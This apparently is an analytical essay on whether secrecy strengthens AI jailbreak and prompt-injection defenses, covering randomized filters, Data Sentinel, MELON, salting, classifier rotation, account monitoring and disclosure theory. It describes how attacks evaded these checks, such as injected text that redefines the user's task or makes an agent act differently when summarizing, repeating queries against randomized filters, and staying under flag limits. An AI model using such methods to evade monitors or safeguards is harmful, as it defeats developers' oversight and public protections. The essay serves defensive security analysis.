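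The random groupings are the key, which has 1,000 bits in this example. Two patterns differ in 50 places on average. If the system tolerates at most 9 mismatches, an attacker typically has to change at least 32 of the 100 answers, without seeing any of them, to get a different label.

Shi and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate as the number of kinds increases. The proof depends on an assumption that they support with experiments, and it covers only attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any reply. They also tested an attack with ten rounds of queries, but excluded attackers who send tens of thousands of queries and choose each one based on earlier replies. That exclusion covers AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which used 660,000 queries.

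### Fresh randomness for each query

A defense can also draw a new secret for each query. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of spam filters and intrusion detectors, and reported that this made them harder to evade. Replacing such a secret takes no extra effort because it lasts for only one query. However, an attacker can send the same query again and get a new draw.

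Suppose a guard classifier blocks any query that scores above its threshold, and the developer draws the threshold at random between 0.3 and 0.7 each time. A query that scores 0.4 passes 75% of the time, and one that scores 0.5 passes half the time. If the attacker repeats a query *n* times and its true pass rate is *p*, the typical error in his estimate of *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a pass rate of 50% and 100 repetitions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which lets the attacker estimate the score to within about 0.02. With a fixed threshold, the attacker would learn only whether the score was above or below it. Randomizing the threshold can therefore reveal scores that yes-or-no answers would otherwise hide.

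Repetition also helps an attacker who doesn't want to learn anything. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a randomized filter, an attacker who submits the same query a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a fixed filter that blocked the query once would block it every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenses meant to withstand white-box attacks should avoid randomness where possible. They describe a problem in deployment that makes randomized defenses less secure than the same defenses without randomness. They also found that removing the randomness makes a defense easier to test and doesn't weaken one that is truly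 robust. Athalye and colleagues had earlier broken a defense that randomly resized images.

Randomness works better when a jailbreak has to pass many checks in a row. If the system chooses at random between two classifiers for each exchange, a jailbreak that fools only one of them passes a single exchange half the time, but passes ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. This may partly explain Anthropic's preliminary finding that choosing at random between two classifiers is more robust than using either alone. A developer could also compute the choice from the query's text and a secret key, so that identical queries always go to the same classifier. The attacker would then have to change the text slightly to get a new random choice.

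### Secret checks against prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that hide a secret inside a check on the model's behavior. Both look for the planted instructions of a prompt injection, not for jailbreaks.

Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret string and some untrusted text, and tells it to repeat the string and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the string, the text has probably distracted it, so the system flags the text. The model is also trained to be especially sensitive to planted instructions. Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks.

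Nasr and colleagues' attack got past Data Sentinel in every case they tried. The planted text redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, so the checking model could still repeat the random string. The attack then made the main model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attack didn't need to discover the string, so making it hard to guess and easy to replace didn't stop the attack.

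However, this attacker had more help than an outsider would have. During training, it received a score that depended partly on how likely the checking model was to produce the secret string. It also had the methods section of the Data Sentinel paper.

MELON, the other defense, protects an AI agent that can use tools such as email. It runs the agent twice. In the first run, it lets the agent work normally and records which tools the agent uses and how. In the second, it replaces the user's request with a hidden instruction to summarize the material that the tools returned. If the agent repeats any of its earlier actions, the user's request cannot be the reason, so MELON treats the material as containing planted instructions.

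Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Without knowledge of the defense, the search succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action only in the first run. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it succeeded in 95% and quickly found texts with instructions for the agent to behave differently when summarizing.

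These two figures are a rare direct measurement of how much protection secrecy adds. The search succeeded in 100% of cases with no defense, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and 5% when he did. Secrecy therefore accounted for 19 of the 24 percentage points, or about four-fifths of the protection, but about three out of four attacks succeeded even when the defense was secret.

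The measurement has several limits:

- It covers one defense on one model. For three other models, Nasr and colleagues give only a single success rate each, between 71% and 89%.
- The test set had 80 cases, and the search ran once on each, with results that vary a lot from run to run. If both rates cover all 80 cases, chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 8 to 30 percentage points for the gap.
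- The informed attacker learned the design and the hidden instruction together, so the figures do not separate the value of a secret key from that of a secret method. Rewording the hidden instruction would probably not have stopped the successful texts as long as it still asked for a summary.
- The uninformed attacker could make up to 800 attempts per case and saw how the agent responded. Ignorance may cost an attacker more when he has fewer attempts or less feedback.

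In the researchers' competition, 11.1% of participants' submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it, so a success took about 250 submissions instead of nine. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These figures come from a single task. No group of participants knew about MELON, so the figures do not show how much of its effect depended on their not knowing.

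MELON's result is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. Its check works because the harmful action conflicts with what the user asked for, and in a jailbreak the user is the one asking for harm.

### Salting

Many companies build products on the same few language models, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against all of those products. Websites once had a similar problem with passwords, which they store in scrambled form. An attacker could scramble millions of common passwords in advance, save the results in a table, and look up any stolen entry. A website can prevent this by adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. The salt makes the table useless, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each salt.

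*Locking it down*, Vörös's work for the security company Sophos, applies this idea to language models by changing how a model represents refusal. As in earlier research, the method first finds the direction in the model's internal numbers associated with refusing. It then trains the model a little further on ordinary and harmful requests, rewarding the usual answers and refusals but penalizing the model when its internal numbers on harmful requests line up with the old direction. The model still refuses, but a jailbreak designed to push against the old direction no longer has the same effect.

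Vörös tested 300 jailbreaks, each a request with a nonsensical suffix, that worked every time on the original versions of two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. After salting, 2.75% worked on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. Ordinary additional training or a different system prompt left about 40% to 60% working on LLaMA-2-7B. Salting did not noticeably change either model's accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge.

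Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) announced an October 22, 2025 conference talk on the method. The proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* (2025), contain no paper on it, so the Sophos article remains the main technical account.

The article reports no attack by someone who knew about the salting. All 300 jailbreaks came from the unsalted models, and Vörös leaves larger models and other kinds of attack to future work. A password salt doesn't have to be secret, because its purpose is to make an attacker start again for each target. The test suggests that salting a model serves the same purpose, but it doesn't measure how much work a new jailbreak for a salted model would take.

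The number of possible salts is also unclear. As described, the method moves the model away from one known direction and includes no random value that differs between customers. Two companies that salted the same model with the same data might end up with similar models and be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks again. Vörös did not report trying jailbreaks from one salted model on another.

A better-informed attacker could look for jailbreaks that survive changes to a model. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an attack on models that companies have adapted from a published one. The attack examines the published model's internal numbers to find directions that separate jailbreaks that carry over to adapted versions from those that don't. It then searches for jailbreaks that work on the original and that these directions mark as likely to carry over. The attack was not designed for salted models,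 whose training deliberately moves the features it relies on, so it is unclear whether it would work on them.

### The schemes against the three tests

| Scheme | Hard to guess? | Can queries reveal or get around it? | Easy to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rearrangement of pixels | Yes | Yes, attacks can work without the key | No, needs a newly trained classifier |
| Taboo Trap | Depends on how many sets of limits are usable | Yes, attacks with many steps succeed | No, needs retraining |
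| Random groupings of labels | Yes | Not in one round of queries, if the proof's assumption holds; open beyond that | No, needs a new set of classifiers |
| Fresh randomness | Yes, for any one draw | Yes, through repeated queries | Yes, it changes by itself |
| Data Sentinel's string | Yes | Yes, the attack did not need it | Yes |
| MELON's hidden instruction | The wording is, but the type of task is not | Yes, in 76% of cases | Yes |
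| Salting | Unclear | Not tested | Partly, needs some extra training |

Secrets that are easy to replace give little protection because attackers can average them out or ignore them. Secrets that are harder to get around are part of a trained classifier, so they are hard to change.

### Changing the defense on a schedule

A company without a true key can still replace the whole defense from time to time. If an attacker needs *T* days to find a new jailbreak and the company changes the defense every *R* days, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

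(*R* − *T*)/*R*, if *R* is greater than *T*

If *R* is no greater than *T*, the share is zero. Five days is a reasonable example for *T*, since nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's public test. The attacker would then have a working jailbreak 29% of the time with weekly changes and 83% of the time with monthly changes.

The formula assumes that the search always takes the same time. Luck plays a part in practice, and several attackers may work at once and share what they find. Suppose instead that the attacker has the same chance of success on every day of his search, so that it takes *T* days on average. The share becomes

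1 − (*T*/*R*)(1 − e^(−*R*/*T*))

If the company changes the defense weekly and the attacker takes five days on average to find a jailbreak, the attacker has a working jailbreak 46% of the time. If the company changes the defense every five days, the figure is still 37%, whereas the simpler formula gives zero.

A larger problem is that old jailbreaks may keep working. If a jailbreak survives a change with probability *s*, the share rises to

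*s* + (1 − *s*)(*R* − *T*)/*R*

Vörös's results for ordinary additional training suggest trying *s* = 0.5, though they concern individual suffixes on one small model. An attacker could also keep a collection of universal jailbreaks. If each of 100 had an independent 3% chance of surviving, there would be a 95% chance that at least one survived.

A jailbreak that has stopped working can still help an attacker find the next one. The new defense may block the exact text but miss a slightly altered version, so the second search may take one day instead of five. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

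| Assumption | Change every 7 days | Change every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every search takes 5 days | 29% | 83% |
| Searches take 5 days on average, but vary | 46% | 83% |
| Searches take 5 days, and half of old jailbreaks survive | 64% | 92% |
| Searches take 1 day because the attacker restarts from an old jailbreak | 86% | 97% |

Changing a cipher's key forces an attacker to start over, but replacing a classifier does so only if the new one makes different mistakes. A company should therefore test each replacement against old jailbreaks and altered versions of them. The share of these that still work and the time an attacker needs to find new ones matter more than how often the company replaces the classifier.

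The share of time is also a poor measure of harm. An attacker can collect his questions while he searches and ask them all within an hour of finding a jailbreak. He keeps the answers even if the defender closes the gap two days later. Frequent changes do more against someone who needs help throughout a long project, or who sells access to a jailbreak.

If the company replaces its classifier weekly instead of monthly, it has to train about 52 a year instead of 12 and check that each one doesn't refuse too many honest users. It can limit this expense by retraining in response to known attacks. In a method called Rapid Response, the developer generates many variations of each newly discovered jailbreak and trains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use this method in working products and that it is part of Anthropic's stricter ASL-3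 protections. The method counters attackers who make small changes to old jailbreaks, but only after the company has seen an example.

Fast retraining also creates a vulnerability. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker can use prompt injection against the process that generates the variations to insert harmful examples into the classifier's training data. A company that retrains this way therefore has to check its new training data as well as its new classifier, which delays the replacement.

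## When secrecy buys time: flags, bans and the attacker's costs

The strongest practical argument for secrecy is that it helps a company discover new jailbreaks, which it must do before it can retrain its classifier against them. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can develop a jailbreak on his own computer, and the company has no chance to detect him until he uses it. An attacker who doesn't know the defense has to experiment on the live system, which will flag many of his attempts. The company can then notice the search, ban his accounts and fix the weakness, perhaps before he finishes.

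For this to work, secrecy only has to keep attackers where the defender can observe them for long enough, even if it never stops them. Kerckhoffs's army had no such advantage, because enemy codebreakers worked on intercepted messages in private and gave no sign of their progress.

Davies and colleagues, for example, set off a great many flags with the 660,000 queries they used against Anthropic's classifiers. A company that judges each query separately can block the flagged ones and still not notice that someone is getting closer to a jailbreak.

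### How batch-level monitoring works

Batch-level monitoring looks for attacks in patterns across many queries or accounts, often after the users have their answers. A company can build it in four steps:

1. It stores each query and answer with the time, the account and any flag. It may also keep payment details and network addresses.
2. Software links queries that probably come from the same person. Several accounts may share a payment card, or may send texts that differ by only a few words.
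3. The software compares the number of flags in each linked group with the number that ordinary users would produce.
4. If the difference passes a threshold, a stronger classifier or a human reviewer examines the group. The company can then ban the accounts and use the texts to retrain its classifier.

The second step is the hardest. When Cunningham and colleagues tried Anthropic's newer classifiers on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. If it flagged half of an attacker's queries, a linked group of 2,000 would contain about 1,000 flags, which is easy to distinguish from ordinary traffic. But if the company fails to link the attacker's queries, it sees a few flags on each of many accounts, and some honest users have a few flags too.

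Anthropic does at least some of this. Under a safeguards plan from 2025, it uses classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the protections for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days and doesn't let customers opt out.

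The same announcement shows how fast a company can respond to a warning. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

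This is good evidence that a company can fix a known weakness in under three weeks. But the warning came from a research report, so it isn't evidence that flags provide such warnings. Anthropic gives no figures for how many attackers its retroactive analysis has caught. It also considered this bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

### An earlier attempt with image classifiers

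Researchers had already tried to use query history to catch people attacking image classifiers. An attacker who can only send queries usually has to submit many nearly identical images to learn which small changes matter. A stateful defense records past images and measures how close each new one is to them. If a new image is too close, the system rejects it or bans the account.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda et al., 2023) describes how these defenses developed. An early one compared each image with the 50 most similar images from the same account and banned the account if they were too close on average. Attackers could get around this by opening more accounts, which cost them very little. A later defense, Blacklight, therefore kept one record for all accounts and rejected similar images whoever sent them. It emptied the record about once a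 day to save space. Every attack failed in its designers' tests, and they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years for even the fastest attack.

Feng and colleagues then broke Blacklight and three other stateful defenses. Their program used its early queries to find how similar two images could be before the defense reacted, then made its later queries different enough to avoid a reaction. It had no information about which defense was in place, or whether there was one. The success rate of the best attacks rose from almost zero to almost 100% on several image datasets.

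Because the defenses reacted immediately, each rejection revealed something about the hidden similarity rule to the program, just as each refusal reveals something about a hidden classifier to an attacker. A chatbot company can reveal less by reviewing queries later and banning a whole group of accounts at once, so that the attacker can't tell which query exposed him. But the delay also gives him time to collect answers. Davies and colleagues recommend combining immediate checks with later analysis, and using several kinds of data.

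Chatbot companies have an advantage here because they can link accounts by payment and timing as well as by content. But comparing texts may be harder than comparing images, since an attacker can ask the same thing in very different words.

### False alarms

Attackers are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate monitor flags mostly honest people. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people searching for jailbreaks. Its monitor flags 99 of those 100, but also one in every thousand honest accounts. That makes about 10,100 flagged accounts, fewer than 1% of which belong to attackers. The company can't reasonably ban them all, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

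False alarms also affect some users more than others. Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards block a query and pass it to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. At a rate of 5%, someone who starts five sessions a day would have 20 flagged sessions after about 80 days. A biologist or a security tester might reach 20 much sooner. A company that bans accounts after a fixed number of flags would therefore lose some of its most legitimate customers, unless old flags expire or the company considers each customer's work.

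A more precise classifier also improves monitoring, because with fewer false flags, each remaining flag is stronger evidence of an attack. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it flags many fewer harmless requests.

### What bans add to the attacker's costs

AISI's 660,000 queries cost only $330, but its accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary attacker would also have to replace the accounts he lost. If he sends *N* queries, the system flags a share *f* of them, and the company bans an account after *b* flags, the number of accounts he needs is

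*N* × *f* / *b*

Only *N* comes from the experiment. Davies and colleagues do not give the share of queries flagged, so assume that it was half, that the company bans an account after 20 flags, and that a new account costs $1. The attacker then collects 330,000 flags and uses up 16,500 accounts, each lasting about 40 queries. The accounts cost $16,500, 50 times as much as the queries.

The table varies two of these assumptions. At $1 each, the number of accounts is also their cost in dollars.

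| Flags before a ban | Half of queries flagged | 10% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66,000 | 13,200 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 16,500 | 3,300 | 330 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 660 | 66 |

At one extreme the accounts cost 200 times as much as the queries, and at the other only a fifth as much. The price of an account matters equally. If requiring a phone number or proof of identity raised it to $10, the attacker would spend ten times as much on accounts in every case.

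The right-hand columns understate the attacker's costs, because they assume he can avoid flags without needing more queries. By the formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer, a reply carries 1 bit when half of the queries pass, but only 0.47 bits when the system flags 10% of them. To learn as much, he would need about 1.4 million queries, which would produce 141,000 flags and use up about 7,000 accounts, for a total cost of $7,700 instead of $16,800. If the system flagged only 1% of his queries, he would need about 8.2 million, and the total would rise again to $8,200. Caution roughly halves his costs in this example, but he still has to trigger some flags to learn about the classifier's limits.

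None of these sums would stop a government or a large criminal group, but they would discourage a hobbyist. If the company notices the pattern early, say by linking the accounts a tenth of the way through the search, and fixes the weakness the attacker was approaching, the attacker loses his progress as well as his money.

### Where the argument fails

The calculation applies only to attackers who search on the live system. In the transfer attack by McKenzie and colleagues, the attacker prepared on a surrogate and sent the real defense at most 40 queries per request, not counting those used to choose the best candidates. If the system had flagged all 40, the attacker would have lost only two accounts. He could hide all but the last few minutes of the search from the company.

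Attackers can also share their results. One person may pay $16,800 to find a universal jailbreak, but if 100 people split the cost, each pays $168, and anyone who finds it online pays nothing. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns in a June 2026 NIST release that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness. Companies have begun to share information too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a voluntary agreement under which signatories exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, according to its *Progress Update*.

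Stolen accounts also weaken the argument, because each has a history of ordinary use and a real customer's payment details, which makes them harder to link to each other. Banning one also punishes its owner. Accounts pooled by volunteers are similarly hard to link, because they belong to different people and their queries may have only their content in common.

The company also can't link conversations it has deleted. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want their conversations deleted at once, but an attacker who gets the same setting leaves much less to analyze. A company could delete the text but keep a count of flags for each account. Even with a 30-day record, a patient attacker could stay below the limit. An attacker with 1,000 accounts, each collecting 19 flags a month, would need about 17 months to collect 330,000. By then the company would probably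 have changed the classifier.

Monitoring doesn't work for open-weight models, because people can download and run them themselves. No provider can see the queries or ban the user. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, estimated that these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. He also reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though testers still succeeded against every system. If a closed model gets better safeguards, an attacker may simply switch to another model that is good enough for what he wants.

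### Measuring safeguards by what it costs to break them

Vassilev has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He therefore proposes aiming for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His approach combines constant testing by a company's own attackers, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage from successful attacks. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he argues that updates make attacks harder because prompts that worked under the old rules may fail under the new ones.

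This aim fits the case for secrecy, since hiding a defense and banning people who probe it both raise the cost of a search. But attackers' resources differ so much that $16,800 would be enough to deter some and trivial to others. A company therefore has to decide which attackers it wants to deter before it can tell whether it has reached Vassilev's equilibrium.

The Frontier Model Forum included the difficulty of finding a jailbreak in the draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that it released in November 2026. The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, assessors give each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four questions:

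- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do with other tools?
- How wide a range of tasks does it work for?
- How easily can someone use it?
- How easily can someone discover it?

A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a very large amount of paid computation, specialized infrastructure or privileged access, and 3 if anyone can look it up. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but the score for added capability limits how much the others can change the rating. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum intends to test this first version on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until December 21, 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it.

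Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026. Under that draft, a jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Keeping the attack secret therefore directly lowers its rating. If the jailbreak's text leaks, the score rises even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. A company that relied on a low score would have to be ready to respond within hours of a leak.

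Both drafts grade the cost of discovery in a few broad levels. FAR.AI has tried to measure it in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so it put the cost for those two above $14,200.

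That last figure is a minimum for this search, and a better method might cost much less. AISI's $330, by contrast, leaves out the months of research behind its attack. The cost of breaking a safeguard therefore depends on the attacker's method, whether he has to pay for that research or can copy it, and whether the company bans him while he searches. A cost estimate is useful for deciding whether to release a model only if it includes all three details.

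## What to disclose, and to whom

A company that knows how hard its safeguards are to break still has to decide who else should know how they work. Publishing this information helps outsiders who want to report weaknesses as well as those who want to exploit them, and people disagree about which effect is larger.

Most security researchers believe, mainly from experience, that openness does more good than harm. Park and Park (2026) tried to give this belief a theoretical basis in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

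### Two searchers and two systems

Park and Park treat the search for weaknesses as a game. Well-meaning searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while malicious searchers exploit it or sell it. Each searcher chooses between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs *k*. Whoever finds a weakness first wins a prize. The prize is worth more to a malicious searcher, because crime usually pays better than a reward for reporting. If several people search the same system, searcher *i* wins with probability

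*w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σ *w*(*s*ⱼ)

where *s* is a searcher's skill, *w* is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone searching that system.

The simplest version has two searchers, and neither knows the other's skill or intentions. The reasoning is easier to follow if both know each other's intentions and are equally skilled, so that each wins half the time when they search the same system. Suppose a find is worth 3 to the well-meaning searcher and 10 to the malicious one, and examining the closed system reduces a searcher's payoff by 2. The table shows their expected payoffs, with the well-meaning searcher's first.

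| | Malicious searcher chooses open | Malicious searcher chooses closed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning searcher chooses open | 1.5 and 5 | 3 and 8 |
| Well-meaning searcher chooses closed | 1 and 10 | −0.5 and 3 |

The well-meaning searcher does better with the open system whatever the malicious searcher does. The malicious searcher can therefore expect 5 if he shares the open system and 8 if he has the closed one to himself, so he chooses the closed one. This is the only stable outcome, in which neither searcher would gain by changing his choice alone. The penalty of 2 deters only the searcher who would have helped, so the owner of the open system receives a report while the owner of the closed system suffers an attack.

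If examining the closed system costs more than 5, the malicious searcher prefers to examine the open one alongside the well-meaning searcher, so nobody examines the closed system and secrecy works. If it costs less than 1.5, there is a second stable outcome, in which the well-meaning searcher examines the closed system and the malicious one examines the open system. Park and Park's own result for two searchers has a matching condition, that the prize is worth at least 2*k* to a malicious searcher. They consider very high costs unrealistic, because people have a long history of finding weaknesses in closed systems.

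### Many searchers

Park and Park then allow for many searchers, whose motivation varies. Let *z* be a searcher's motivation, *V* a system's value as a target, and *P* the searcher's chance of finding a weakness there first. With the subscripts O and C for open and closed, the searcher chooses the closed system if

*z*(*V*_C *P*_C − *V*_O *P*_O) > *k*

Only searchers whose motivation is above some cutoff will examine the closed system. Malicious searchers tend to be more motivated, so they make up a larger share of those above the cutoff than of searchers overall, even though the formula doesn't include intentions. In one of Park and Park's numerical settings, a fifth of all searchers are malicious, and motivation follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 for malicious searchers and 1 for the others. Malicious searchers then make up 40% of those who examine the closed system if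 the cutoff is 2, and 65% if it is 4.

Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers, a well-meaning searcher is more likely to be the first to find the weakness in any open system than in any closed one, and a malicious searcher is less likely to be. The proof assumes that malicious searchers generally value finds more, that they are more common among the very highly motivated, and that both groups are equally skilled.

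Another condition is that some well-meaning searchers, however few, can examine open systems without effort. Park and Park consider this reasonable because people sometimes find weaknesses by accident. If searching always took even a little effort, only the most motivated searchers would remain in any system as the number of searchers grew, and the mix of intentions could become the same in open and closed systems. They expect their conclusion to hold in practice for realistic numbers of searchers, but their theorem does not cover this case.

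The number of searchers needed can be small. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits on this number for a range of settings in which a fifth of searchers are malicious. When malicious searchers were on average twice as motivated as the others, an average of 28 searchers or fewer was always enough. When they were only about 5% more motivated, the limit ranged from 15 to 4,303.

### How well the model fits jailbreaks

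Park and Park count a system as more secure if a well-meaning searcher is more likely to find its weakness first. This makes sense if the owner then fixes the weakness. But AISI describes its attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers as a general method for finding jailbreaks, not a single flaw a company can patch, and warns that improving the classifiers may not be enough to stop it.

Suppose a well-meaning searcher is first with probability *g*_O in an open system and *g*_C in a closed one, and a report leads to a working fix with probability *r*. Openness then raises the chance of a fix by

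*r*(*g*_O − *g*_C)

In the two-searcher example, *g*_O is 1 and *g*_C is 0. Openness therefore raises the chance of a fix by 100 percentage points if every report leads to one, but by only 30 if three reports in ten do. Park and Park discuss the related problem that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. They argue that this would strengthen their result by discouraging well-meaning searchers. It may strengthen their prediction about who finds weaknesses first, but the owner also benefits less when a well-meaning searcher finds one first.

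The value of *r* for jailbreaks probably varies widely. Anthropic quickly fixed the weakness that Amazon's researchers reported, but AISI's attack still evaded Anthropic's classifier when Zhu and colleagues tried the attack again.

Park and Park's game also leaves out monitoring. In it, a closed system is harder to examine, but its owner learns nothing from the search. If a chatbot company published its classifier's weights, it would make well-meaning research easier, but it would also lose its chance to notice malicious searches.

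Park and Park use "open" broadly to include documentation, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and an offer to pay for reports. Their result therefore doesn't show that a company has to publish its classifier. The company could make research easier by letting outsiders attack its chatbot without fear of a ban or a lawsuit, while keeping the weights secret.

### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

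Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questioned the blanket rejection of obscurity. Shannon assumed that the attacker knew the system and had unlimited computing power. Modern cryptography began when Diffie and Hellman dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, since real attackers can't finish every calculation. But cryptographers still assume that if a program that breaks the system exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic asked why they should limit the attacker's computing power but not his ability to invent programs.

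AISI's attack illustrates the difference. It cost little to run but took months to invent, so an attacker who had the money but didn't know the method would have failed. Pavlovic hoped that designers could make such ingenuity a measurable barrier by creating programs that are hard to work out in the way that some calculations are hard to reverse. He presented this only as a possibility. Invention also differs from calculation because one person can do it for everyone else. Once somebody publishes a working program, other attackers can use it without inventing anything.

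Pavlovic's other argument is that security definitions make security look more one-sided than it is, because they let attackers query a system as they like but don't let the system learn anything about the attackers. An attacker trying to enter a fortress needs to find only one gap, so the defender has to close them all. Once inside, though, the attacker has to hide every sign of his presence, because the defender needs only one to find him.

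Someone probing a chatbot is in a similar position, since a single link between his accounts can expose him. This supports keeping the monitoring secret, because an attacker who knows which signs the company looks for can concentrate on hiding them.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Swire (2001), a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, asked in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* why soldiers rely on secrecy while programmers distrust it. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but is much less useful against later ones if he survives and tells them where it is. The defender can respond by digging several pits, or by filling some in and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that each attack is like a first attack.

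The value of hiding a defense depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they tell each other, and how easily the defender can change the defense. The first three factors weigh against hiding a defense in a public chatbot, because attackers can try many times, learn something from each refusal, and easily share a universal jailbreak.

The company can at least replace its classifier, but a retrained classifier may keep many of the old one's weaknesses. That would limit the benefit of replacing it, just as new pits help Swire's defender only if they are in different places.

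Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera. A trospasser who falls into a pit discovers it, but he can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. In a 2004 version of the work, Swire used the variable *L* for how much an attacker learns from each attack. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire thought secrecy helped the defender a great deal in surveillance.

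An attacker can notice a guard classifier whenever it blocks something. With account monitoring, the company can record flags for weeks without giving him any sign, although he eventually learns from a ban that something he did attracted attention. Hiding the rules for linking accounts and deciding on bans is therefore likely to protect a company for longer than hiding the classifier.

### Who needs the information

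Swire's 2004 article also considers how much disclosure helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four combinations that he distinguished:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Disclosure tends to help defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can reach them all privately or order them to install a fix. A company that sells software to thousands of businesses is in this position. An army can identify its own people, tell only them about a weakness, and order them to deal with it, so it gains little from telling the public.

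Like the army, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the defense and can install a fix without telling its users. The public therefore needs fewer technical details than it would for software that people maintain themselves. But if thousands of businesses download the same open guard model, all of them need to hear about its weaknesses, and a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

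Different parts of a safeguard also belong in different cells of the table. A broad description of what a classifier blocks gives attackers little they couldn't guess, and it lets users and outside experts criticize the policy. The classifier's weights would help both attackers and defenders a lot, which is an argument for sharing them with selected testers. The precise limits for banning accounts would help attackers considerably, and few outsiders could do much to improve those limits.

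### Transparency for AI

Sunoo Park, who co-wrote the game-theory paper, had earlier compared transparency in computer security and AI. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) call the approach that most security researchers now favor "security by transparency". They accept that hiding a well-built design can make it harder to attack, but object to relying on this and to the habits it encourages. They see transparency as a set of principles for deciding what to tell whom, and don't call for companies to publish every detail.

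One recommendation is that developers state precisely what a system does not protect against. A company could say that it built its guard classifier to stop people with limited skill and a limited number of queries, and that it doesn't expect the classifier to stop a well-funded team. Attackers would learn little from this, but customers and regulators would know that they need other protection against such a team.

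Hall and colleagues also argue from the history of anonymized data. Companies and governments once assumed that removing names from a dataset made it safe to share. Researchers then identified people in datasets that AOL and Netflix had released, and organizations became more cautious because they had seen the attacks work. Similarly, a company may easily dismiss a theoretical weakness to jailbreaks until somebody gets forbidden answers from its product.

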